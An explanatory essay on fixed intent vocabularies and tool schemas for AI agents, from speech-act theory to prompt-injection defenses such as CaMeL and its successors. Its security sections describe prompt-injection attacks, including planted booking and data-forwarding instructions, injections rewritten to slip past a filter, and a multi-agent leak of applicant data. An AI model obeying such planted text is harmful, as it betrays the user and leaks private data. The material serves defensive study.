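# Can a fixed list of permitted intents express what users want AI agents to do?

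## What it means to give an agent a fixed list of intents

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that takes a request in ordinary language and carries it out in other software. It may read a calendar, send a message or pay a bill. Developers usually restrict what such a program can do. Many of them give it a fixed vocabulary, which is a finite set of action or message types, chosen in advance, that the agent cannot go beyond. An entry in this list is often called an "intent", which in software means a named type of request with defined fields. For example, "move an event" is an intent with fields for the event, the new day and the new hour. An intent in this sense differs from what the user wants, which may be larger or vaguer than any entry on the list.

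If an agent has a fixed list of intents, a program can check each proposed step against the list before it takes effect and block any that doesn't match. However, users may ask for things that nobody listed. Fixed vocabularies for software agents go back to KQML and FIPA-ACL, two message languages of the 1990s, and are now used to control phone assistants, the tools that chatbots use and some automated payments. The designers of the early languages drew on speech-act theory, a branch of the philosophy of language whose distinctions still help show what a list can specify and what it leaves open.

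### Saying something, and doing something by saying it

The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin studied sentences that do something rather than report something. A groom who says "I do" marries by saying it. In *How To Do Things with Words* (1962), Austin then distinguished three acts that a speaker may perform with a single utterance. The locutionary act is saying words with a certain sense and reference. The illocutionary act is what the speaker does in saying them, such as warning, ordering or promising. The perlocutionary act is the effect the speaker brings about by saying them, such as persuading or alarming someone. In one of Austin's examples, a man says "You can't do that". He protests in saying it, and by saying it he may stop his hearer or merely annoy him.

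"Speech act" is now the usual name for the illocutionary act. The words alone do not settle which speech act a speaker is performing. A hearer can understand the sentence "It is going to charge" and still not know whether it is a warning or a remark.

Austin's student John Searle put the distinction into a formula. Searle, in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (1975), writes a speech act as F(p), where F is the force of the utterance and p its content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* illustrates the split with a door. "Is the door shut?", "Shut the door!" and "The door is shut" share one content, that the door is shut, and differ only in force. Searle sorted the forces into five classes according to the point of the act:

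- Representatives commit the speaker to something's being the case. Stating, predicting and concluding belong here.
- Directives try to get the hearer to do something. Orders, requests and invitations are directives, and so are questions, since they ask the hearer for a speech act in return.
- Commissives commit the speaker to a future course of action, as promises and pledges do.
- Expressives convey a psychological state about some matter, as in thanking or apologizing.
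- Declarations make something so by declaring it: "You're fired", "I appoint you chairman". Nearly all of them need an institution and a speaker with the right position in it.

Austin estimated that a concise dictionary would yield between 1,000 and 9,999 verbs for speech acts. Searle thought much of that variety misleading, because many of the verbs differ in something other than the point of the act. For example, "insist" and "suggest" differ in strength, and "announce" and "confide" may differ only in style. Setting these differences aside, he concluded that there are "a rather limited number of basic things we do with language".

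Searle's five classes are some help to anyone designing a vocabulary, but they classify only the force of an utterance (F), not its content (p), and a request can be about anything. The features that Searle put aside are also still part of what people mean. In later work with Daniel Vanderveken, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes, he described each force by seven features, including its strength and the special way, if any, in which the speaker must achieve its point. A command and a request have the same point, but a speaker who commands does so from a position of authority. People also perform one act by way of another. "Can you pass the salt?" has the form of a question about ability but normally works as a request, so a system that maps speech onto a list has to work out which act the speaker intends before it can pick an entry.

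### One action in three notations

Suppose an assistant has to move a dentist appointment to Thursday at ten. In the style of the 1990s languages, it would send the calendar program a message like this one:

```
(request
  :sender    assistant
  :receiver  calendar
  :language  SL
  :ontology  appointments
  :content   (move-event dentist-0412 Thursday 10))
```

The word "request" is the performative, the label that states which speech act the message performs. The ontology field names the shared set of terms used in the content. In a similar example from *The KQML Language*, the performative is "ask-one" and the content is a question about the price of IBM shares. The message format of FIPA, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, has thirteen such elements. The performative corresponds to F in Searle's formula, and the content corresponds to p.

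Voice assistants used a different notation. In Google's *Intents*, a guide for developers who build conversations for Google Assistant, an intent represents a task. The developer writes training phrases, which are examples of what a user might say, and marks the parts that the software should extract as typed parameters. Those values then fill slots, the blanks that the task needs:

```
intent:           MOVE_EVENT
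training phrase:  "move my [dentist appointment] to [Thursday] at [ten]"
slots:            event = dentist-0412
                  day   = Thursday
                  hour  = 10
```

When a user said something that fit none of the developer's intents, Assistant looked for another app that could handle it. If it found none, it triggered a system intent named NO_MATCH, and the app asked the user to try again. Google also let developers define a "free form text" intent that captured all input, so even this fairly strict design could accept requests the developer had not anticipated.

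With function calling, also known as tool calling, the language model writes the call itself. The usual format is JSON, a plain-text notation for names and values:

```
{ "name": "move_event",
  "arguments": { "event_id": "dentist-0412",
                 "day": "Thursday",
                 "hour": 10 } }
```

All three notations express a request to move the same appointment, but their fixed lists cover different things. In the first, the list covers kinds of speech act, and the content can be any expression that both programs understand. In the other two, the list covers tasks. The JSON call has no performative, and in Searle's terms every function call is a directive to the program that runs it.

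The way agents choose a call has also changed. In *Contemporary Agent Technology*, Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025) compare older agents, which followed plans that named known operations, with language-model agents, which infer from a description that a tool would help and then compose the call. They judge the newer method more flexible but harder to predict or verify. In *Beyond Self-Talk*, Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) consider the older languages, with their "discrete vocabularies and brittle parsers", ill-suited to open-ended tasks. Function calling keeps the discrete vocabulary but replaces the parser with a model that can handle ordinary speech.

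### From schema to checked call

A model can call only what it has a description of. That description is the schema, the machine-readable definition of an action's name, its fields and the values each field may take. For the appointment it might look like this:

```
{ "name": "move_event",
  "description": "Move a calendar event to another day and hour.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
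      "event_id": { "type": "string" },
      "day":  { "type": "string",
                "enum": ["Monday", "Tuesday", "Wednesday",
                         "Thursday", "Friday"] },
      "hour": { "type": "integer" } },
    "required": ["event_id", "day", "hour"],
    "additionalProperties": false },
  "strict": true }
```

The keyword "enum" introduces a closed set of values, here the five working days. OpenAI's *Function calling*, the company's guide for developers, describes the exchange in five steps:

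1. The application sends the model the user's request together with the schemas.
2. The model returns a tool call, or several, or none.
3. The application runs its own code with the arguments from the call.
4. It sends the result back to the model.
5. The model answers the user or makes further calls.

The model only produces text that proposes moving an appointment, and the application can check that text and reject it between the second step and the third. In OpenAI's sample code, a short routine compares the name in the call with the known functions and raises an error if it finds no match. A developer can add other tests there, such as whether the event belongs to this user. These tests are ordinary code, so they give the same answer every time, while the model's answers can vary.

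Much of OpenAI's advice is about writing a list that leaves little room for error. A light switch function with separate fields for "on" and "off" permits a call that sets both, so one field is better. If the application already has the order number, the refund function should have no field for it. OpenAI also suggests a soft limit of fewer than twenty functions at the start of a turn, because accuracy is higher with a small set. Developers with more functions can let the model search for and load others as needed, or restrict a given turn to a subset.

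Constrained decoding prevents some of the mistakes that checking a finished call can only catch afterward. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains that software first converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for building valid text. After each token, the software uses the grammar to work out which tokens could come next and sets the probability of all others to zero, so the model can't pick them.

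The permitted set changes as the text grows. *Earley-Driven Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Structured Decoding* (2025) gives the example of a simple JSON grammar that, after an opening brace, allows only a quotation mark, which starts a field name, or a closing brace, which ends an empty object. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) notes that the technique needs no change to the model or the prompt.

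Let p(v) be the probability that the model gives to token v, and Z the sum of p over the permitted tokens. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) defines the new probability q(v) as p(v)/Z for a permitted token and zero for any other. Suppose the model is about to fill in the day, and each word is one token. It gives "whenever" a probability of 0.6, "Thursday" 0.3 and "Friday" 0.1. "Whenever" is not in the enum, so its probability becomes zero. Z is 0.4, so Thursday's probability rises to 0.75 and Friday's to 0.25. The call will be valid, but it will name a particular day when the model's most probable answer was that the user did not care which, and nothing in the finished call will record the substitution.

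The method works for producing well-formed calls. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o, its main model in August 2024, matched complicated schemas 93% of the time through training alone and 100% of the time with constrained decoding, while a GPT-4 model from 2023 scored below 40%. On another test of schema-conformant JSON, *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) similarly found that every model tested did best with a grammar built from the specific schema, second best with a grammar for JSON in general, and worst with no constraint.

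The guarantee covers only the form of the output. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) states that it does not ensure that the output will ever finish or that it means the right thing. OpenAI likewise warns that values inside a valid object can be wrong, and that a refusal or a length limit can break the format. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* explains that the wording of a field's name influences what the model writes next, because the name comes before the value in the text. Two lists with identical types but different labels may therefore lead to different calls.

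### Three levels at which a list can be fixed

An action can be correctly described in many ways. Austin observed that the same act could be described as shooting a donkey, firing a gun, pulling a trigger or moving a finger. The designer of an intent list has to choose among such descriptions, and three levels of description are common.

| Level | Sample entries | What an entry settles | What it leaves open |
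|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of speech act | request, inform, promise | The point of a message | Everything the message is about |
| Task-level action | move_event, send_message | The task and its fields | The reason for it, and its place in a larger plan |
| Low-level primitive | click, type, scroll | One movement on a screen | What the movement achieves |

The top and bottom rows of the table need only very short lists, and neither list restricts an agent much. An agent limited to "request" and "inform" can still request anything, and one limited to clicking and typing can do nearly anything a person can do at the same computer. OpenAI's Computer Use tool is of the second kind and operates software through its screen. A program that checks such an agent receives the coordinates of a click, but it can't determine whether the click opened a file or deleted it without information about what was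 on the screen.

Task-level names are more informative. A reviewer who reads "move_event" knows roughly what is about to happen. But the list gets longer, since each new kind of task needs its own entry, and somebody has to think of it beforehand. Most of the argument over fixed vocabularies concerns this middle level.

### Counting the possible calls

The number of actions on a list is a poor guide to how much the list restricts an agent. If a list has twenty actions, each with three fields that can each take ten values, the agent can make 20 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 20,000 distinct calls. That is few enough for a program to check them all before release and mark those that should need the user's consent.

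If one field on one action accepts any string (a free-text field), the list still has twenty actions and looks as strict as before, but nobody can go through all its possible calls in advance. An ordinary keyboard gives 95 possibilities for each character, so there are about 10^198 different strings of 100 characters.

*Decode-Time Grammars* measures this kind of freedom in bits, by adding up the base-2 logarithm of the number of tokens that the constraint allowed at each step of a finished output. If every choice in the closed list takes one token, a call has about 14 bits of freedom. A free-text field of 100 tokens, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens all permitted at each step, adds about 1,660 bits.

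A fixed list of intents can easily include free-text fields. The introductory example in OpenAI's guide is a function that fetches a horoscope. Its only field, the star sign, is a plain string with a note that it should hold "an astrological sign like Taurus or Aquarius". The schema accepts any text, and only the note steers the model towards the twelve signs. An enum would have limited the function to twelve possible calls. The guide's email function has a field for the message body, which has to be free text because a fixed set of messages would defeat the function's purpose.

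The same guide shows an even more general tool, which runs arbitrary Python code. A vocabulary with that one entry is finite and closed, but it restricts almost nothing. Developers can narrow a text field with a pattern, as OpenAI does for timestamps, but a pattern again restricts only form. The guide's pattern requires a month name and a day of one or two digits, so it accepts the 99th of February.

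Combining listed actions by sequence, loop or condition, known as composition, also increases the total. The closed list of 20,000 calls allows about 3 × 10^21 sequences of five calls. Each call in a sequence may pass its check without anyone having considered the whole sequence.

### The dentist appointment

An invented request shows how these pieces meet. A user tells an assistant: "Move my dentist appointment to a day when my sister can drive me, and don't tell work why." The assistant has a small vocabulary for calendars and messages:

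```
find_events(person, week)
find_free_times(person, week)
move_event(event_id, day, hour)
send_message(to, text)
```

The assistant can find the appointment with find_events, and move_event is plainly the action the user wants, but the assistant doesn't have a value for the day.

No intent on the list finds "a day when my sister can drive me", so the assistant has to build that search from other intents. It can fetch the free times of the user and the sister and keep the hours that overlap. But a gap in the sister's calendar does not mean that she has the car that day or is willing to drive. The user needs a commissive from her, a commitment to drive, and the assistant can get it only by sending her a message and reading the reply, both of which are free text. The dental practice has to agree as well. Changing the entry in the user's calendar does not move the booking unless the practice's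 system is connected to the calendar. If it isn't, the assistant must also write to the practice, wait for an answer, and perhaps start again with another day. The vocabulary can express all of these steps, but the list does not include the plan that connects them, and the decisive steps happen in the text of messages.

"Don't tell work why" is harder to express because it limits every other action the assistant might take rather than asking for one, and none of the four entries has a field for such a limit. Suppose the user's manager asks about Thursday morning and the assistant calls send_message with the manager as recipient and the text "She is at the dentist". Because send_message is on the list and both fields hold strings, the call passes every check described so far, even though the user asked the assistant not to do this. Searle's remark about announcing and confiding applies here.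 The two can share their point and their content, so a list that sorts acts by point can't distinguish them.

A developer could add to the list. A "private" setting on events would hide the title from colleagues who can see the calendar, but it would not affect how the agent words its messages. A rule against all messages to work would be too strict, since the user may be happy for her manager to know that she will be away, but not why. A field for "information to withhold, and from whom" comes closer, but its contents would again be free text. A discreet human assistant would also probably guess or ask about things the user has left unsaid, such as whether a vague excuse is acceptable and whether the sister may know.

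People who build and study agents answer gaps like this in three ways. Some would close the list. They accept that the agent will refuse part of such a request in exchange for a check on every step and some protection against prompt injection, in which a model wrongly treats text in a web page, file or message as an instruction. Others would leave open what can be expressed, because they doubt that anyone can write down in advance what people will want. Still others would fix a few acts and set permissions for each task, so the dentist request would determine who may learn what. The choice depends on whether listed acts mean the same thing in every system, how much of what people ask for a list covers, what an agent can no longer do when it can act only through the list, and how people work around a list that does not fit.

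## The case for a closed list checked before the agent acts

Most people who favor a closed list work in computer security, and they start from a weakness of language models, which may follow instructions hidden in the text they read. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a simple room for two nights, and the agent reads hotel descriptions on a booking site, one of which includes the words "always book this hotel". A person would take this for advertising, but a model may take it for an order and book the room, even if a cheaper one nearby suits the user better. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives this example, which is a mild case of prompt injection. An emailed instruction to forward the user's inbox to a stranger works the same way.

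### Why the limits belong outside the model

Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) that the user's request and the hotel's text reach the model as one stream of tokens. Nobody knows a reliable way to make a model follow instructions in one part of that stream and treat the rest only as data. Willison compares this to SQL injection, an older attack in which a website runs text from a form as if it were a database command.

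Developers have trained models to ignore planted instructions, and have put a second model in front of the agent to screen them out. Both measures reduce successful attacks, but an attacker can keep trying, so Willison counts a filter that catches 99% of injections as a failure. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite an injection over six rounds, telling it only how often each version had worked. PIGuard, a filter built to detect injections, had stopped all the standard attacks on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but 28% got through after the rewriting.

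The alternative is to assume that an attacker will sometimes fool the model, and to limit what a fooled model can do. In *Agent Safety is a Box*, Brooker describes this as putting the agent in a box, meaning a layer of deterministic code that decides which tools the agent can call and with what arguments. Brooker is an engineer at Amazon Web Services, which sells such a layer. He argues that people build agents because agents improvise, so a safeguard that restricts the model's reasoning also makes the agent less useful. A limit on tool calls leaves that reasoning unrestricted.

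Such a limit also makes the possible loss easy to calculate. Suppose the outer code permits one refund per order, for no more than the purchase price. If a shop has 1,000 open orders of $40 each, the agent can refund at most $40,000, even if it reads a new kind of prompt injection. This maximum holds only if the agent has no other way to reach the outside world. In Brooker's design, the agent runs in an environment that can send network traffic only to the gateway where the rules apply.

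### Designs from the strictest to the loosest

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They describe six designs that follow this principle to different degrees.

The strictest design is the action selector, in which the model turns the user's request into an entry on a fixed list. A shop's chatbot might have three entries: fetch a link to the last order, open the password settings, and open the payment settings. The model never sees what the action returns, so an injection hidden in the order data can't affect it. The drawback is that developers have to do most of the thinking in advance. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an assistant that sorts a user's files, and conclude that with hard-coded commands it would lose most of the benefit of a language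 model, which is the ability to search by rough description.

In plan-then-execute, the agent commits to its list of calls before it reads any results. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, the plan has two steps: read today's calendar, then write an email to the boss's address. A malicious calendar invitation cannot add a third step or change the address, but it can change the body of the email, which the agent writes from the calendar. Even a short plan may allow more than it appears to. If the file assistant commits to the commands for finding and moving files, an injection can steer it into finding private files and moving them to a shared drive.

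Developers can narrow this opening by restricting what a model can return after reading untrusted text. Suppose an agent must find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. It starts a separate copy of the model for each file, and each copy can answer only yes or no to whether the file is one of those invoices. Whoever wrote the file therefore controls one bit, by the earlier measure of a schema's freedom. At worst, a malicious file passes for an invoice, which its author could also have achieved by sending a real one.

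Many tasks need more than a yes-or-no answer. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed a more general arrangement with two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and chooses the actions, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. When the quarantined model extracts an email address, the privileged model receives only a placeholder such as $VAR. It can address a message to $VAR, and ordinary code fills in the real address when sending it.

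### CaMeL: a program whose values carry labels

The placeholder protects the choice of action but not the value. If the web page contains a false address, the quarantined model may extract it, and the agent will send the intended message to the wrong person. In 2025 Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), a system that keeps Willison's two models and adds a record of where every value came from.

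The dentist appointment from the previous section can show how it works. Suppose the user says: "Ask my dental practice for Thursday at ten. Their address is on their website." The planning model, which is CaMeL's privileged model, sees this request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python, along these lines:

```
page    = read_page("dental practice")
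address = ask_quarantined("Find the email address", page,
                          type=EmailAddress)
send_message(to=address,
             text="Could I come on Thursday at ten instead?")
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program one line at a time:

1. It fetches the page and stores the text as a value. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the two labels that each value carries: Sources, which records where it came from, and Readers, which records who may see it. Here the source is a public website.
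2. It passes the page to the quarantined model, which has to return something in the form of an email address. The address came from the page, so it inherits the page's label.
3. Before it sends anything, it runs the policy for send_message. A policy is a short Python function that receives the proposed call, its arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. A sensible policy here would allow only recipients whom the user has named or already knows.

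Suppose a visitor's review on the page gives a false address for the practice. The planning model never sees the review, so the program stays the same. The quarantined model may return the false address, but the label still marks it as coming from a website, so the interpreter refuses the call or asks the user to approve it. The interpreter would do the same with the true address, because the label records only the source.

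The Readers label can express part of "don't tell work why", a wish the earlier vocabulary had no field for. If the calendar entry's label lets only the user, the sister and the practice read it, the interpreter can block a message to the manager whose text comes from that entry. But somebody has to attach the label. The request also gives the planning model the word "dentist", which the model could write into a message without using the labelled entry.

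CaMeL still has a closed list of tools, but it lets the model combine them freely with sequences, loops and conditions. The model has to finish writing the program for each task before any untrusted data arrives, and the program is then fixed.

### What CaMeL stops and what it costs

Researchers usually test such systems on *AgentDojo*, a simulated environment with 97 realistic tasks, such as managing an email account or making bank transfers, and 629 test cases in which an attacker has planted an instruction. How often an attack succeeds against an undefended agent depends largely on the model. Ma and colleagues found that the standard attack worked on GPT-4o-mini in 87.5% of the cases where the user had left the choice of action to outside text. Against Claude Haiku 4.5, it worked in 0.3% of all cases.

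Others have since run CaMeL's published code on the same tasks, and the security result holds up well. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of the 629 attacks succeeded, but that the agent using CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when nobody was attacking it. SecureClaw, a competing system that lets the model read each result before choosing the next call, completed 59 but let some attacks through. Its developers ran this comparison themselves, but Ma and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested ten defenses on five models. CaMeL was the most effective defense overall, but it reduced task completion more than any other defense on four of the five models.

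A low attack success rate can make a system that often stops early look better than it is, because an agent that does little can do little harm. *MetaPermit* (2026) examined 5,581 attacks in which CaMeL stayed safe but failed to do the user's task. In 4,706 of them, the agent made at most two tool calls and then stopped, often returning raw material such as the text of a bill. *MetaPermit* used one model, MiniMax-M2.7, without adapting CaMeL to it, so CaMeL might do better with a model that is more capable of writing complete programs.

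*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) separated the effects of the fixed program and the labels. It used AgentDojo's banking tasks, which combine 16 requests with nine attacks each, for 144 pairs. In 97 of those pairs, the attack needs a tool that a program written for the request would never include, such as a money transfer when the user has asked for a summary of recent spending. A plan made in advance stops these attacks without any labels. With CaMeL's policies switched off, attacks on one of the models still succeeded in three of 141 runs on the harder pairs. With the policies on, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 18 of 48 ordinary runs, about half as many as before. On these tasks, then, the fixed program provided most of the protection, and the labels caused most of the drop in completed tasks.

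The policies reduce task completion so much because many ordinary requests require the agent to act on something it has read. If a user says "pay the bill in this file", the amount and the recipient come from the file, and a strict policy can't distinguish that from an attack. Garby and colleagues point to a similar system, TypeGuard, which completed 15 of 21 workplace-chat tasks with its policies off and 8 with them on.

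Two successors from 2026 recover much of the loss. Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori, whose program can specify in advance that a particular value from outside will be trusted. Randori completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL does without policies, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to make whatever payment was specified in a file, and the attacker had rewritten the file.

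The other successor, TACIT, gives up the fixed plan. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) have the agent write its steps in Scala, a programming language whose compiler can track which files, network connections and other resources each piece of code uses. Secret data arrives in a wrapper, and the agent's code may transform the contents. If a program tries to send them anywhere, the compiler rejects it before any of it runs. The agent may read untrusted text and change its plan, because the compiler also checks whatever code it writes next. Odersky and colleagues found no significant loss in completed tasks. By Garby and colleagues' count, TACIT resisted all but one of 1,926 attacks on AgentDojo. These studies used different models and numbers of runs, so their figures can't be used to rank the systems.

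### Checking a whole plan, and a chain of agents

CaMeL checks each call when the agent is about to make it. As the earlier count of possible sequences suggested, every call can pass while the sequence as a whole does something nobody wanted. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore added a stage that examines the complete program before any tool runs. Their software turns the program into a map of every path it could take, and tests the map against rules written in temporal logic, a notation for what must hold at each point in time. For the dentist request, a developer might want this rule:

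A[ ¬move_event U read_reply ]

A means "on every path", ¬ means "not" and U means "until". So on every path, the agent must not move the appointment until it has read the sister's reply. If some path breaks the rule, the checker returns that path as a counterexample, and the planning model uses it to repair the program. Finding the fault before the plan runs saves the agent from carrying out a plan that would fail at its last step and then undoing the earlier steps. However, the checker can't determine how many times a loop will run, so it allows for any number and rejects some safe plans.

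The protection can also fail between agents. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL without additional policies. A user asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague named Julie on Slack. One agent read the applicant database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to email the data to an outside address. A second agent coordinated the work, and a third sent the messages. The first two treated the database text as untrusted and kept to their programs. But the coordinating agent pasted the summary into its request to the third agent, which treated that request as coming from its user. The third agent wrote a program that sent the summary to both Julie and the outside address.

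Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving the agents two channels, one for instructions and one for data. The receiving agent's planning model reads only the instructions. On a version of AgentDojo extended to several agents, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases with no defense, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and 0.0% with the two channels. Agents again completed fewer tasks with the two channels, but the drop was smaller with stronger models and modest with the strongest. If that trend continues, part of CaMeL's poor score in the earlier tests is due to the models that wrote the programs.

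### Simple rules in narrow domains

All of these systems are built for an agent that reads hostile text. Many companies have the simpler problem of an agent that breaks their own rules without any attacker. For example, an airline's agent may cancel a flight the customer has already taken, because the rule against it exists only as a sentence in the prompt.

Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, asked how many such rules ordinary code could enforce. They went through the requirements in three benchmarks and sorted them by hand:

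| Domain | Requirements that code can enforce | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service | 42 of 51 | 82% |
| In-car voice assistant | 17 of 18 | 94% |
| Medical records assistant | 34 of 57 | 60% |
| All three | 93 of 126 | 74% |

Of the 93 enforceable requirements, 88 needed only a simple check. Most often, this check tested the arguments of a call, such as whether the ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. The other five, all in the medical domain, required tracking information or the order of events.

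The remaining quarter fell into four groups: rules about tone, rules against making things up, rules about the order in which to hold a conversation, and rules that need common sense. The last group includes the rule that the airline's agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Hong and colleagues note that a developer could make this rule enforceable in code by blocking compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". But a customer who writes "I want my money back for the delay" would then get nothing.

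Hong and colleagues then ran agents with and without these checks. Without them, between 20% and 78% of runs broke at least one enforceable rule, even though every rule was in the prompt. With the checks no run did, as one would expect when code refuses the call. The share of tasks completed did not fall in any of the three domains:

| Test | Model | Without checks | With checks |
|---|---|---|---|
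| Airline | GPT-4o | 36% | 48% |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant | GPT-5 | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records | GPT-5 | 59% | 67% |

The two airline gains are small enough that they could be due to chance, while the other two are statistically significant. Hong and colleagues suggest that when a call is refused, the error message explains what was wrong, so the agent can try a permitted route instead of finishing with a wrong result.

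The evidence on this point conflicts. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of how to specify and enforce limits on agents. One of those studies blocked 94% of unsafe actions by agents doing customer transactions, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Nobody has repeated that study, but it suggests that refusing individual calls helps only if the rules also cover those routes.

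The 74% also comes from a favorable selection of benchmarks. Of the 80 safety benchmarks that Hong and colleagues reviewed, only seven stated requirements precisely enough to check, and the airline and in-car benchmarks were two of those seven. The medical benchmark had no checkable rules, so the researchers had a language model write them. None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents had checkable rules that applied across tasks. Hong and colleagues conclude that companies should prefer agents with a narrow job, where somebody can write down what the agent must never do.

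### What the check guarantees, and what it leaves out

If the checking code has no faults, a closed list prevents an attacker from making the agent take an action that isn't on it, even if the attacker controls every web page and message the agent reads. If the agent also writes its plan before reading anything untrusted, the attacker can't add a step to the plan either. Peters-Gill and colleagues call the second property control-flow integrity. Outside text can still affect which of the plan's existing branches the agent follows, so a plan with the step "if the practice says yes, move the appointment" depends on what the practice writes.

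The checking code can itself have faults. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's labels could leak a secret through a step that the program skips. For example, a program might set a public flag to "rich" and change it only if the account balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips the change, so the flag keeps its public label even though it reveals that the balance is high. To prevent this, Garby and colleagues wrote Randori's interpreter in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and proved that its labels do not leak in this way.

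Even faultless code does not ensure that the values are right. In the schedule example, an injection can rewrite the email that the boss receives without anything in the plan looking wrong. Labels and strict types reduce this risk, but they can't eliminate it when the user has asked the agent to act on someone else's words. Garby and colleagues note that CaMeL's original tests included a successful attack of this kind, in which the user had told the agent to pay as a document instructed. CaMeL's designers treat the case as outside what the system is meant to prevent, which is fair as a matter of design, since no rule about sources can distinguish an honest bill from a forged one in the same file. The exclusion still leaves a large gap, because the guarantee is strongest for users who have already said exactly what to do, and Ma and colleagues observe that people typically leave the details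 to the agent.

Requests such as "do everything on my to-do list" are at the far end of this range and name no action. The planning model can't write a useful program for them without seeing the list. In Garby and colleagues' tests without policies, CaMeL's planning model instead wrote a loop that read each instruction in a file and called whichever tool matched. The program was fixed in advance, as the design requires, but it let whoever had written the file control what the agent did, and two attacks succeeded this way.

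The check also gives no protection against a misread request. A planning model might treat a gap in the sister's calendar as time when she can drive, and move the appointment without her agreement. Every call would be on the list, and no attacker would be involved. Brooker answers that better prompts, training and context make the agent succeed more often, and the outer code limits the damage when it doesn't. On that view, an agent that misreads a request has served the user poorly, and developers should use hard limits to prevent the mistakes they can't accept.

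Many designs ask the user about doubtful cases. CaMeL's own designers warn that people who must approve one action after another stop reading what they approve. Willison shares this worry and adds that writing security policies is hard even for someone with two decades of experience in the field. Good default policies would help, but somebody has to write them and update them as the tools change.

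Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept that their designs prevent agents from doing arbitrary tasks, in exchange for a guarantee. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on the current kind of language model can be reliably safe, so they ask instead which useful agents people can build securely today. In their design for a furniture shop's chatbot, the software compares each message with a list of requests that a well-meaning customer might make. They acknowledge that the chatbot will refuse a harmless request if the developers did not think of it and nothing on the list resembles it.

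## The case that what people want cannot be listed in advance

Developers can add an entry when a shop's chatbot refuses a harmless request that nobody listed, but critics of closed lists doubt that adding entries will ever be enough. They argue that people settle much of what they mean while talking, and often find out what they want only when they see some of the possibilities. Economists who study contracts add that nobody can foresee every circumstance in which an instruction will apply. In software, the dispute goes back to The Coordinator, a 1980s office message program that asked people to label their messages with speech acts.

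### The Coordinator and the conversation for action

The ideas behind the program came from Fernando Flores, a former finance minister of Chile, and Terry Winograd, a Stanford computer scientist who had spent years on getting computers to process ordinary language. They used Searle's classes to describe office work as a web of requests and promises. They thought email gave people more messages to read without showing them who had promised what.

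A user of The Coordinator who wanted something from a colleague chose "Request" from a menu and entered a recipient and a subject. She then wrote the request in her own words, and the program prompted her for up to three dates: for the reply, the finished work and a reminder. *Computer Systems and the Design of Organizational Interaction* (Flores, Graves and colleagues, 1988) explains that the program did not interpret what she had written. A request between two colleagues who often had lunch together could be the single word "Noon?". In Searle's notation, the menu fixed the force F of the message and left its content p open.

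The program also kept track of what could happen next. Winograd (1987), in *A Language/Action Perspective on the Design of Cooperative Work*, sets out the model behind this, which he calls the conversation for action. It has a small number of states, and each speech act moves the conversation from one state to another. Suppose the user from the dentist example had asked her sister for a lift in this way:

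| State | Possible move | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | The sister promises | Promised |
| Requested | The sister makes a counter-offer, such as Friday | Counter-offered |
| Requested | The sister declines, or the user cancels | Closed without a lift |
| Counter-offered | The user accepts | Promised |
| Counter-offered | The user makes a counter-offer of her own | Requested |
| Counter-offered | The user cancels | Closed without a lift |
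| Promised | The sister reports that she has done it | Reported |
| Promised | Either of them cancels | Closed without a lift |
| Reported | The user declares that she is satisfied | Closed and satisfied |
| Reported | The user does not accept the report | Promised |

The menu depended on the state of the conversation. Once the sister had promised, she could no longer choose "Decline", but she could choose "Report-completion" or "Cancel". The program could also show a user everything she had promised, or every conversation in which somebody was waiting for her. If a message fit none of the moves, the user could send it as "Free-form", which left the state unchanged. The person who made a request decides when it has been fulfilled; the model doesn't define this. Winograd notes that the two sides may have understood the request differently and will then need to talk.

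The published accounts of how people used the program are brief, and several come from its designers. *Computer Support for Cooperative Work* (De Michelis, 1990), a paper for business clients, describes a trial with 15 employees of the phone company Pacific Bell. They reacted badly to the structured language. De Michelis blames this mainly on how much training the program required. Each employee took a four-hour course and then needed at least two more hours of individual help. By the end they still doubted that the program was worth the effort of learning.

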